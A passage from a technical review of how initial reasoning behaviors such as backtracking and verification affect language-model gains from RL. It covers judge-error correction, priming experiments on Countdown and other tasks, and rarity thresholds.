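| Revisions correctly labeled | 4.5% of sentences | 13.5% of sentences |
| False alarms | 19.0% of sentences | 4.3% of sentences |
| Rate according to the judge | 23.5% | 17.8% |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.79 |

The true rate of revisions triples, but the judge's labels show it falling by about a quarter. Before RL, 95% of the sentences are not revisions, so a modest error rate on them produces four times as many false positives as correctly labeled revisions. Kappa would be 0.52, or "moderate", if the researcher pooled equal numbers of sentences from both models. Calculating it separately for each model would reveal the problem.

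### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true rate from the rate it reports. The observed rate combines the real instances that the judge finds with its false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

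For the base model in the example, the corrected rate is (0.235 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 5%. For the trained model, it is (0.1775 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 15%. The correction recovers both true rates and therefore the right trend.

The correction works only because it uses a separate specificity for each model. Pooling the two sets of sentences would give a single specificity of about 0.87 and corrected rates of 13.6% before RL and 6.2% after it, so the trend would still be in the wrong direction. If the judge does better than chance, applying the same correction to both groups can't change which one has the higher rate.

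The estimates of sensitivity and specificity also have to be precise. If the researcher measured the base model's specificity as 0.83 instead of 0.80, the corrected rate would be 8.9%. At 0.77, it would be 0.7%. Errors of this size would be common with 60 sentences that aren't revisions, because the standard error of a specificity of 0.80 is then about 0.05. Sensitivity is even harder to estimate for a rare behavior. At a true rate of 5%, a random sample would need about 1,000 sentences to include 50 revisions. A stratified sample needs fewer, but the researcher must then weight the error rates.

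A weak judge makes the problem worse by shrinking the denominator. In Kou and colleagues' 40-passage audit, the Qwen judge had a sensitivity of 0.268 and a specificity of 0.939, which gives a denominator of about 0.21. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate would therefore become an error of almost five points in the corrected rate. The formula can also produce impossible results. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, it corrects an observed rate of 15% to −7%, which is a sign that at least one of the inputs is wrong for the text being judged.

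Error rates measured on one set of traces may not hold for another model, task or prompt. The formula also applies only to yes-or-no labels, such as whether a sentence is a revision or a trace contains backtracking. It can't correct an average count per trace, where a judge may split one check into several or merge separate checks.

Kou and colleagues decided that their audits were too small to support corrected rates, so they treated the judge's results as exploratory and based their main claims on direct measurements of the text, such as how often "wait" appears. Those measurements avoid the judge's errors but describe wording instead of behavior. When a study is about behavior and the judge's error rates are uncertain, it may be better to report the rate from the human-labeled sample alone, with its wide interval, than to use those error rates to correct a much larger set of judge labels.

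## Testing whether initial behaviors drive improvement in Countdown

When a study only compares a judge's labels with training gains, any errors in the labels carry over into the result. Gandhi and colleagues also changed the text that models trained on before RL, then checked whether the gains from RL changed too. Their experiments are the main evidence that a base model's initial behaviors affect how much it improves.

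### Two base models under the same training

The study began with two base models of about 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Each trained for 250 steps on Countdown games, half with three numbers and half with four. At every step, the model wrote four attempts of up to 1,024 tokens at each of 256 games. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong one earned 0, and using the required format earned a bonus of 0.1.

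The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction, whereas GRPO compares it with the rewards for other attempts at the same question. Gandhi and colleagues found PPO more stable across settings and say informally that other algorithms gave similar accuracy.

The two models started at a similar, low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to climb. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

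A possible explanation is that the models behaved differently before RL. In the labeled traces, Qwen-2.5-3B initially showed all four behaviors at substantially higher rates than Llama-3.2-3B, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. (The paper charts these rates but does not list the numbers.) The larger Llama generally used the behaviors more than the smaller one, but still rarely backtracked. During RL, verification and backtracking became more common in Qwen as its accuracy rose, while Llama-3.2-3B showed little of either throughout.

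The two 3B models started at a similar accuracy in Countdown, so a head start is unlikely to explain the gap. But the models differ in pretraining data and many other ways, and comparing two models can't show which difference mattered. The 70B model suggests that size alone doesn't produce much backtracking. Gandhi and colleagues did not train it with RL, so it gives no evidence about whether a large model with few of the behaviors would also stall.

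### Priming the models before RL

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the initial behaviors drove improvement by priming both models with a short round of SFT before RL. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples. For each mix of behaviors, it solved 1,200 games under a prompt that specified which behaviors to use and prohibited the others. The researchers trained the models on 1,000 of these solutions for five epochs and kept the other 200 for evaluation.

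| Priming examples | What they contain | Result after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Qwen about 60%, Llama about 30% |
| All strategies | All four behaviors | Llama improves about as much as unprimed Qwen |
| Backtracking only | Backtracking, with the other three prohibited | Substantial gains |
| Three pairs | Backtracking with verification, subgoal setting or backward chaining | Substantial gains |
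| Empty trace | No reasoning before the answer | About 30–35% |
| Filler trace | Placeholder tokens, matched in length to the all-strategies examples | About 30–35% |
| Wrong answers only | All four behaviors, but every solution is incorrect | Same as all strategies with correct answers |

Both models gained substantially from RL after priming with backtracking. In a thread about the paper, Gandhi (2025) singled out the combination of backtracking and verification. But all five mixes include backtracking, so the results can't show whether verification or subgoal setting would have been enough without it.

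The "backtracking only" examples may not isolate backtracking either. A solver usually has to notice that an attempt has failed before abandoning it, so some checking may have remained even though the prompt prohibited it.

In models primed with all four behaviors, RL made backtracking and verification more common and subgoal setting and backward chaining less common. But subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted through RL when the priming examples had paired them with backtracking alone. One possible reason for the decline is that Countdown has so few combinations of numbers that a model can do well by trying them and checking the results, with little benefit from planning.

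The filler traces tested whether more tokens before the answer were enough to improve accuracy. They apparently were not, since accuracy stayed close to that of unprimed Llama. Priming with empty traces also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviors it had shown before. However, neither control contains ordinary reasoning, so a model that learns to write placeholder tokens, or nothing, loses that as well as the four behaviors. A closer control would have used solutions of similar length and format that worked straight through the calculation without checking or backtracking.

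The wrong-answer examples addressed another concern, that Claude's solutions had simply taught the models how to solve Countdown. Llama did as well after training on failed solutions as on correct ones, so it didn't need to see correct answers. But the result doesn't show that the quality of the reasoning is irrelevant, because a model can still learn a lot from a failed solution. For example, a model trying to reach 84 might calculate 9 × 7 + 4 × 3 = 75, reject it, try (9 + 4) × 7 − 3 = 88, and give up. The arithmetic is right, each attempt uses every number once, and the text shows how to move on from a failure.

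Gandhi and colleagues also conclude that reasoning patterns from weaker models could help train more capable ones. Their experiments did not test this directly, because the wrong answers they used came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was far more capable than either model they trained.

### Continued pretraining on text rich in the behaviors

The priming examples all came from Countdown, so the models could have learned habits specific to that game. Gandhi and colleagues therefore tried a second intervention with more varied text. They took the behavior-rich and behavior-poor documents they had sorted from OpenWebMath and used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both sets as tagged questions, thoughts and answers. Each corpus had 8.3 million tokens, less than a millionth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3-Base.

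Two versions of Llama-3.2-3B went through continued pretraining, one on behavior-rich text and the other on behavior-poor text, and then RL on Countdown. The behavior-rich version reached about the same accuracy as Qwen and kept using the behaviors throughout RL. The behavior-poor version improved only a little and behaved much like the original Llama.

This is a better control than the empty and filler traces. Both corpora contained real mathematics in the same format, and the same model rewrote them, so those features can't explain the difference on their own. The behavior-rich documents also weren't about Countdown, so it is less likely that Llama gained only from practicing the game.

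But the rewriting introduced another difference. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt for the behavior-rich corpus explicitly asked for thoughts containing the behaviors, and the prompt for the control did not. The main text describes the rewriting as preserving the natural presence or absence of the behaviors in the source documents, but Qwen-2.5-32B may have added checks and changes of approach that weren't in those documents. It could also have made the thoughts longer or more detailed in other ways.

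The extra instruction matters most for practical advice. If the behaviors came mainly from the source documents, a developer could help a model by selecting better web text. But if they came mainly from the rewriting, the developer would need another model to add them, which is closer to priming with Claude's solutions. A fairer test would give both sets the same rewriting prompt, or rewrite each set both with and without the instruction.

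The documents may differ too. A forum post in which someone corrects a mistake is more likely than a textbook proof to contain backtracking, and it may also be easier or more conversational. Still, both interventions changed Llama's gains in the direction Gandhi and colleagues predicted, which is much stronger evidence than the initial comparison with Qwen.

### How rare a behavior can be

Gandhi and colleagues explain their results by pointing out that RL can strengthen only what a model samples and what earns a reward. If a behavior occurs independently in a share p of attempts, the chance that at least one of four attempts at a game contains it is:

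1 − (1 − p)⁴

If a behavior appears in 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of four attempts contains it is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. If it appears in 30% of attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. GRPO would therefore rarely compare an attempt that contained the rarer behavior with others that did not. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a paper on what this kind of training changes, cites a similar explanation for why a model can lose the ability to solve some hard problems during RL, which is that small groups of attempts can miss the rare successes on those problems.

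But Gandhi and colleagues used 1,024 attempts per training step, not four, so a behavior with a 1% rate would still occur about ten times per step, and about 2,560 times over the whole run if its rate never changed. With PPO, an attempt can also earn a positive advantage by beating the critic's prediction, regardless of the other three attempts at the same game. The 4% figure therefore overstates how hard a rare behavior would have been to learn in this study.

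A simple model helps to show what else matters. Suppose a single adjustable number controls the log-odds that an attempt will contain the behavior. Let a be the accuracy of attempts with the behavior and b the accuracy of attempts without it. The average accuracy is then pa + (1 − p)b, and it changes with the adjustable number at a rate of:

p(1 − p)(a − b)

The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01 when p is 1% and 0.21 when p is 30%. If both behaviors had the same benefit, training would initially push the common one about 21 times as hard as the rare one. Learning the rare behavior would start slowly but could speed up as the behavior became more common.

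The sign depends on a − b. If attempts with backtracking succeed no more often than the others, RL should not strengthen backtracking, however common it is. A base model that seldom backtracks may also do it badly, by losing track of the unused numbers or reaching the token limit. RL would then make backtracking rarer. Priming could help because it makes backtracking more frequent and gives the model practice at doing it well.

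Some evidence from outside Countdown supports the idea that RL builds on what a model already samples. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using greedy decoding, answered incorrectly before RL but correctly after it. With 64 sampled responses per problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once.

But a long run can also produce combinations that a large sample from the base model doesn't contain. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown after removing all games built on 15 related solution patterns. One of these was A/(B + C) + D. In 1,024 responses to each test game, the base model never used that pattern correctly on a game that called for it. After RL, the model did so 619 times. The base model had occasionally written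 the pattern on other games, but training on different patterns taught it when to use this one. A solution pattern is narrower than a cognitive behavior, but the result suggests that a base model's initial behavior is an imperfect guide to what it can learn over a whole run.

### A controlled test of the threshold

It is hard to know how rare a useful behavior is in an ordinary language model, or how often it would succeed. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a small world in which they could set or calculate both. They trained models from scratch, most with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million text games and then applied GRPO.

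In each game, the player must get past obstacles to leave a room. For example, a chest is locked, and beside it are a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt produces the same message either way. After two failures with the key, the chance that the lock has changed is:

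0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) ≈ 57%

With one attempt left, switching to the hammer is better whenever this chance is above about 44%, so the player should switch after two failures. Switching is a simple analogue of backtracking, since the player abandons an approach that keeps failing and tries another.

The researchers varied how often the training games showed this switch, from 1 in 23 decisions made after two failures to 1 in 23,000. The models learned to switch at about the rate they had seen. Each standard RL run then gave the model 102,400 attempts and rewarded it only for leaving the room in time.

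Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch for all nine rules that the researchers tested, 138 learned to switch for none, and 19 were in between. When switching was common enough in the training games, RL usually taught the model to do it at the right time. When it made up 1 in 232 decisions or fewer, none of the 90 runs learned it. RL even cut the model's small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

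Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed from a count made before RL. For each problem, they estimated q, the chance that one attempt would switch at the right time and win. The chance that a group of N attempts contains at least one such win is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Summing this over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of groups with a win of this kind. When that number was about 10, one run in ten learned to switch. At about 35, half did, and at about 80, nine in ten did.

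The calculation is the same as 1 − (1 − p)⁴, except that q covers only attempts that both contain the behavior and win. The researchers also counted groups over the whole run, which addresses the objection that a model trains on more than four attempts.

The number of successful groups explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. The model learned to switch in nine runs out of ten with groups of 4 or 16, but in only one out of ten with groups of 256. With groups of 256, the attempts cover only 400 problems. The lock has changed in about 20 of those, so the model can have at most about 20 successful groups, however many times it tries each problem. When the model was given the same 400 problems eight times each, it learned to switch in ten runs out of ten.

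More training also taught models a behavior they had seemed unable to learn. When the switch appeared in only 1 of 232 decisions, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated the training with four and eight times as many attempts. Of 20 runs, 15 learned to switch, close to the 15.1 their formula predicted. With the same total amount of training, nine seeds in ten succeeded in one long run, but only three in ten succeeded at least once when the researchers divided the run into eight restarts from the base model.

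In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during RL, yet its probability of switching tools for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned from its successes with the other rules to change tools after failures in general. RL can therefore improve a decision it never rewarded, as long as it rewards a related one often enough.

These findings support the general idea behind Gandhi and colleagues' explanation, but a behavior that seems missing because it stays rare through 250 steps might become common after 2,000. Near the threshold, two runs with the same settings can also have opposite outcomes by chance. Gandhi and colleagues do not appear to report how much their results varied across repeated runs, so we can't tell whether Llama would always have stalled.

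A rough calculation suggests that rarity may not fully explain Llama's plateau. Its run contained 64,000 groups of four attempts. If 35 successful groups were also enough for even odds in Countdown, a behavior would need to appear in a successful attempt only about once in 7,300 attempts. Llama-3.2-3B probably reached that rate for at least some of the behaviors, although no one has published the count. If so, either Countdown requires many more successes, or Llama's rare attempts at these behaviors did too little to raise its accuracy.

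The threshold would probably differ in Countdown. In the lock game, switching is a single action, and it is the only way to win once the lock has changed. In Countdown, backtracking takes many tokens, and a model can also win with a lucky guess, so the benefit of backtracking is harder to detect. The lock game used a simple artificial language, its models had at most 85 million parameters, and the researchers did not test PPO. They changed the training recipe in twelve ways, including the learning rate and model size, and successful groups remained the best predictor each time. But the number required varied, and lower learning rates needed two to three times as many. The researchers also looked at OLMo-3 7B, but it could not play whole games reliably enough for the same test.

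### Other explanations for Llama's plateau

Llama-3.2-3B may have stalled because it had trouble with something more basic than checking or backtracking. Park and colleagues used a reward much like Gandhi and colleagues', with 0.1 for the format and another 0.9 for a correct answer. Their smaller models often learned to earn the format reward first. They stopped reasoning and answered immediately, which made their responses much shorter. In some runs, the models later began to reason again and improved, while in others they never did.

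With four attempts per game, Llama-3.2-3B kept using this shortcut. When Park and colleagues started with eight attempts per game, it stopped using the shortcut in two of three runs. Even then, it didn't learn to use its reasoning properly. It mostly guessed one expression, then padded the response with repeated answers or gibberish. A guessing model could still solve some games, so the final accuracy of about 30% in Gandhi and colleagues' run doesn't rule out a similar failure.

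*OctoThinker* (2025) also compares Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B under RL and reports much the same result. Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer. Llama typically opened with a box for the final answer and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. A judge would probably find few of the four behaviors in such a response, but the response also contains little ordinary reasoning, so the low rates could reflect a broader problem with producing useful text.

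Park and colleagues suspected that Llama needed more practice with the format, so they gave it a brief round of SFT. After 50 updates, Llama-3.2-3B learned during RL in much the same pattern as Qwen. But the training examples showed more than the format, so the change may not have come from format practice alone. One example, with the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 and a target of 24, lists three expressions that miss the target, each marked "(Incorrect)", and ends with 8/(3 − 8/3), marked "(Correct)".

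The verdicts compare each result with the target, so they fit the definition of verification. The model then drops each failed expression and tries another, which resembles backtracking even though the text contains no explicit statement of it. Park and colleagues chose the failed expressions at random, so the model could learn little from them about which combinations to try. Their result is consistent with a format problem, a lack of these behaviors, or both. The result of priming Llama with Claude's solutions is ambiguous in the same way, because Llama learned a format and a writing style from them as well as the four behaviors.

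Other research suggests that format may partly explain why Llama did so well after training on wrong answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that as few as ten examples with corrupted content can substantially improve a model's reasoning scores. It interprets this as a sign that SFT may mainly teach models to imitate a format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, changes related to formatting came first. About 86% of the total strengthening of the model's internal features took place in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly.

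Base models can also have trouble following instructions. In *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a training recipe for Qwen gave negligible gains on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers switched to the instruction-tuned version because the base model didn't reliably follow instructions, which made it harder to extract answers to reward. But instruction tuning doesn't always solve the problem. In a blog post, Sharma describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown with GRPO for 256 steps without getting any step-by-step reasoning. Adding a carefully chosen example to the prompt during RL could double the reward and change which behaviors the model used. The example can supply both a format and a way of reasoning, so this result doesn't separate their effects either.

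A plateau can have an even simpler cause, such as a token limit that is too low. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a Countdown run whose reward stayed flat because a limit of 256 tokens cut off every response before it could earn a reward. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of responses were cut off, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of about 3. Gandhi and colleagues already used the higher limit. But the same settings can still suit one model better than another, so it would help to know how many of each model's responses reached the limit and how many had a readable answer.

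The two models' pretraining could explain all of these differences. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) identifies mid-training as a common explanation for why Qwen models respond better to RL than Llama models. This is compatible with Gandhi and colleagues' account, because Qwen could have learned the behaviors from mid-training on worked reasoning. Such training would also have given Qwen more mathematical knowledge and more practice with the kind of text that RL rewards.

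### Whether the behaviors help or are necessary

Gandhi and colleagues call the behaviors a causal factor in improvement, and their two interventions, priming and continued pretraining, support this for Countdown. Llama gained much more from RL after training on text that contained the behaviors than after training on empty traces, filler or mathematical text with few of the behaviors. The interventions don't establish how much of the gain came from the behaviors themselves. Continued pretraining controlled for format better than priming did, but its two rewriting prompts differed.

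Their claim that the behaviors are necessary is much stronger than the claim that priming helps, and the evidence for it is weaker. Priming helps if a model improves more with it, but the behaviors are necessary only if no other route, such as longer training, larger groups or different problems, leads to the same gains. Llama's plateau after 250 steps doesn't rule out those routes, and some other models have since improved without showing the behaviors at the start.

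The Qwen run primed with empty traces comes closest to testing whether the behaviors are necessary. The priming suppressed behaviors Qwen already had, and the model then improved less than it did without the priming. But the priming suppressed all written reasoning, so the result shows only that Qwen needed to write some kind of useful reasoning. Removing backtracking while leaving ordinary calculation in place would be more informative.

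Whether a model improves also depends on more than its initial behaviors. Park and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on different sets of games. None of the three runs on games with only three numbers learned to solve them properly, while all three runs on games with only four numbers did. The model's initial behaviors were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the games or from chance, and the consistent results within each set make chance a less likely explanation.

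Gandhi and colleagues ran RL on only one game, with one small model from each of two families. Two base models are too few to establish how strongly initial behaviors predict gains across models. A more decisive experiment would prime separate copies of Llama on sets of examples with the same format, length and accuracy, but with backtracking in 0%, 1%, 10% or 50% of the examples. If backtracking itself matters, the gains should rise with its frequency. If the 0% group did just as well, practice with the format and ordinary reasoning would be the better explanation. Each version would need several runs, because a single run near a threshold could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

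## Repeating the priming test on other tasks

Gandhi and colleagues primed models for a single game, and every mix of behaviors they tried included backtracking. Later researchers have primed models for other puzzles, arithmetic, logic and web search, sometimes with better controls. Each study is easier to judge if we know what the priming examples added, what the compared versions of the model had in common, and how well each version did after RL.

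### Varying the number of backtracks

Cai and colleagues came close to measuring how the number of backtracks in priming examples affects later RL training. They primed copies of the same model on examples with a fixed number of backtracks, then trained each copy with RL. The tasks were Countdown, Sudoku and Arc-1D, a puzzle in which the solver compares rows of cells before and after a change, infers the rule and applies it to a new row. An example with one backtrack makes one mistake, returns to the last valid decision and continues correctly from there. Within each task, the copies had the same puzzles and rewards. All three models were already instruction-tuned, so the results are better evidence about priming than about the initial behaviors of base models.

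The table gives accuracy after RL, in percent:

| Task | Backtracks per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 0 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 91.5 |
| Arc-1D | 1 | 86.9 | 92.1 | 85.3 |
| Arc-1D | 2 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| Arc-1D | 3 | 84.8 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| Countdown | 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| Countdown | 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
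| Countdown | 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Sudoku | 1 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| Sudoku | 10 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

Zero backtracks worked best for Arc-1D, one for Countdown, and five or ten for Sudoku. But the smaller Qwen model's Sudoku scores are erratic. It scored 14.4% with zero backtracks, 0.0% with one, 28.9% with five and 0.0% with ten. There is no obvious reason why one backtrack would be worse than none when five are better than either, and the other two models show no such pattern. More likely, two of the runs collapsed for reasons that have little to do with the number of backtracks. Cai and colleagues do not appear to report repeated runs, so any single score could be unusually high or low. Llama scored only 1.7 percentage points higher with ten backtracks than with five, though the paper calls this markedly higher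 accuracy.

The Countdown result is more reliable because it recurs across models. One backtrack was also best for a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 47.6% with one and between 29.3% and 35.2% with zero, two or three. If all four amounts were equally good, the same amount would be best for all four models only 1 time in 64. For Sudoku, the safest conclusion is that five backtracks were better than none, which held for all three models.

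RL alone took Qwen2.5-3B to 47.9% on Countdown, 23.4% on Arc-1D and 0.0% on Sudoku. Priming with examples that contain no backtracks raised the Arc-1D score to 90.1%, so most of the benefit there must come from something other than backtracking, probably the hand-written rules the examples demonstrate. On Countdown, the same kind of example made the model do worse than it did with no priming. A Countdown solution without backtracks lists the right steps but doesn't show how to find them, so a model that imitates it may learn to guess once and stop.

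The versions also differ in output length. For Countdown, the paper lists average outputs of 109 tokens with zero backtracks, 796 with one, 883 with two and 745 with three. Length can't fully explain the results, because the version with three backtracks produced about as much text as the version with one but had less than half the accuracy. But between zero backtracks and one, output length also increased about sevenfold, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking.

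Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracks. They base this on three tasks that differ in many ways besides difficulty, including how the researchers built the examples. Two of the tasks were also about equally hard for the untrained 3B Qwen model, which solved 0.4% of Countdown problems and 1.8% of Arc-1D problems. Varying the difficulty within one task, for example by using three, four, five or six numbers in Countdown, would test the claim more directly.

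In a small test on MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 20.8% after priming on examples without a backtrack and 25.7% after priming on examples with one. The examples without a backtrack used the solutions that come with the problems, while a much larger Qwen model rewrote the examples with one, so the gain could come from the rewriting as well as the backtrack.

### Wrong, mismatched and minimal examples

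Gandhi and colleagues found that Llama did as well after priming with wrong answers as with correct ones. Cai and colleagues repeated this comparison with traces that models had written themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with RL on eight tasks, sampled its traces on new problems, and separated the correct ones from the incorrect ones. Sudoku had no correct traces because the model never solved a puzzle. They then primed fresh copies of the original model on one group or the other and ran RL again. On all but one of the tasks they could compare, accuracy moved in the same direction whether the priming traces were correct or incorrect. In Countdown, the two primed versions of the 7B model finished at 37.5% and 40.5%.

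Priming failed when the researchers shuffled the examples so that each question came with the trace and answer for a different question. In Countdown and Arc-1D, the reward rose slightly over the first 60 to 80 updates and then stopped improving. One printed trace contains a calculation of 885, a statement that this is wrong, a return to step 2, a new result of 933 and a statement that this matches the problem. The answer it then gives doesn't follow from those steps. A judge would probably label verification and backtracking in this text, though neither helps to reach the answer. The form of backtracking is therefore not enough for RL to produce sustained gains, at least when the priming has broken the link between question and reasoning.

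An experiment without any of the four behaviors complicates the picture. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, primed the base model OLMo-2-1B before RL on grade-school word problems. Some versions saw only eight tiny examples, each with a question, one line of reasoning and an answer. In one of them, the question asks for 655 + 115 and the reasoning gives 26. The table shows how often each version solved a problem in at least one of two attempts after RL:

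| Priming examples | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Full set of correct worked solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight tiny examples with correct sums | 60.9% |
| Eight tiny examples with wrong sums | 69.3% |

None of the tiny examples checks a result, backtracks or plans, yet they raised accuracy by at least as much as thousands of real solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that priming mainly teaches the form of a response and that RL then finds the reasoning. Their scoring method supports the claim about form, since they counted an answer only if it followed a particular marker. With 32 attempts per problem, RL alone reached 80.1% and priming added less than ten points, so the unprimed model could solve most of the problems at least occasionally.

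False arithmetic seems unlikely to add eight points, so the gap between correct and wrong sums may reflect how much these runs vary. The researchers also tested only one small model on problems that rarely call for search. Their result shows that format alone can produce a large priming gain. This makes format a serious alternative explanation for Llama's improvement in Countdown, but they did not test it there.

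Nonsense sums worked when shuffled traces failed because the tiny examples still repeat the numbers in the question, which teaches the model to reason about the problem it has been given. There were also only eight examples, so RL has less to undo.

### The four behaviors against ordinary reasoning

The original priming experiment had no control model trained on ordinary reasoning in the same format. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to adding one. They used Gandhi and colleagues' prompts to have DeepSeek-V3 write examples with the four behaviors. For comparison, the same model wrote ordinary step-by-step solutions, and a program generated a third set that was perfectly accurate. Each set contained 8,000 examples. The researchers tested Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and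 averaged the results over three runs.

One task was knights and knaves, a logic puzzle in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie. Priming with the four behaviors led to substantial gains from RL, but so did priming with ordinary solutions. Much of the benefit on this task therefore seems to come from learning to reason in the teacher's style. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek-V3 may check its work without being asked. The four behaviors also helped on iGSM, a set of artificial grade-school word problems.

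The program's solutions were flawless but prepared the models poorly on both tasks. This seems to conflict with the success of Cai and colleagues' program-written traces in Arc-1D. One possible reason is that those traces include reasoning about which rule to choose, while a bare derivation gives the model little to vary during RL.

Yao and colleagues propose that variety matters more than any particular behavior. They had DeepSeek-V3 analyze each model's mistakes, write 25 reasoning instructions to address them, such as different ways to recover from an error, and then write solutions that followed those instructions. Priming with these solutions gave the best results after RL in nearly every comparison, although the four behaviors were slightly better for Qwen-0.5B on iGSM. Llama-3.2-1B improved less when the solutions used only 4 instructions, with the number of examples unchanged. But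 the instructions were based on the model's own errors, so the full set may have beaten the four behaviors partly because it fit the task better, not only because it was more varied.

### Why some examples prepare a model better

Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, offer a mathematical account of what makes a model ready for RL. (Two of the researchers also worked on the study of 25 instructions, so the two projects aren't fully independent.) Their measure, per-step influence, estimates how much one update on a single training question changes the model's expected reward on other questions. For GRPO, it has roughly this form:

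influence ≈ learning rate × √(α(1 − α)) × (C₊ − C₋)

Here α is the share of attempts at the training question that are correct. C₊ is the average effect that making a correct attempt more likely has on the other questions, and C₋ is the same for an incorrect attempt.

The square root comes from the way GRPO calculates advantages. With 4 correct attempts out of 16, the advantages are about 1.73 for correct attempts and −0.58 for incorrect ones. The correct attempts make up a quarter of the group, so their total weight is 0.25 × 1.73, or 0.43. The incorrect attempts have a total weight of 0.75 × 0.58, also 0.43, and both equal √(0.25 × 0.75). This factor peaks at 0.5 when half the attempts succeed and falls to zero when all succeed or all fail.

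The other factor depends on how much different attempts share. Two attempts influence each other strongly if the parameter change that makes one more probable also makes the other more probable. An update generalizes when correct attempts at one question reinforce correct attempts at others, and incorrect attempts don't.

To raise both factors, Cen and colleagues added three behaviors to existing solutions. "Subgoal computation" writes out the intermediate results of a complicated expression, which is narrower than subgoal setting. "Information analysis" gathers the known facts before a step. In "reflection", the text tries to work out a quantity too early, notices that something is missing and goes back, much like backtracking. The table compares ordinary and enriched solutions on iGSM and on arithmetic reasoning problems from PromptBench, with accuracy before and after RL:

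| Model and task | Ordinary solutions | With added behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, iGSM | 40.2% → 46.2% | 44.8% → 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, iGSM | 38.0% → 57.2% | 59.2% → 89.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, iGSM | 29.6% → 31.0% | 40.4% → 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, PromptBench | 13.6% → 37.8% | 2.2% → 55.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, PromptBench | 12.6% → 27.8% | 6.0% → 47.6% |

Both versions used the same number of original solutions and the same RL settings. On PromptBench, models primed on the enriched solutions were less accurate before RL than models primed on the originals, but far more accurate after it. On iGSM, models primed with the added behaviors produced a mix of right and wrong attempts on more questions, and their estimated influence per update was higher. Both findings fit the theory, but they don't show that influence caused the gains, because the researchers compared only a few kinds of priming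 and estimated influence at the start of a run that lasted at least 100 steps.

Some of the improvement may also come from easier arithmetic. Every step of the enriched solutions included subgoal computation, and breaking a calculation into parts makes an error in each part less likely. When Cen and colleagues added one behavior at a time, each one helped Qwen2.5-1.5B. For Llama-3.2-1B, no single behavior gave much more than a marginal gain from RL, and only the combination worked well.

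Cen and colleagues varied the probability of adding reflection and information analysis. Any amount above zero gave better results than none, with only small differences between amounts. But in Cai and colleagues' Countdown experiment, going from one backtrack to three cut accuracy by a third to a half or more, depending on the model. The designs may explain the disagreement. Cen and colleagues scattered behaviors at random, so the model trained on solutions with and without them, and RL could adjust the rate. Cai and colleagues put the same number of wrong turns in every example, which could teach a model to make three mistakes before answering, even on an easy problem.

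### Priming web search agents

Agents that search the web face different problems, such as unreliable pages and conflicting sources. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, therefore looked for new behaviors instead of adopting the four from Countdown. They chose 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly and Qwen3-1.7B did not. Gemini models compared each pair of runs, proposed reasons for the success and merged them into four behaviors:

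- **Information verification:** checking a finding against several sources and citing evidence
- **Authority evaluation:** judging which sources are reliable when they conflict
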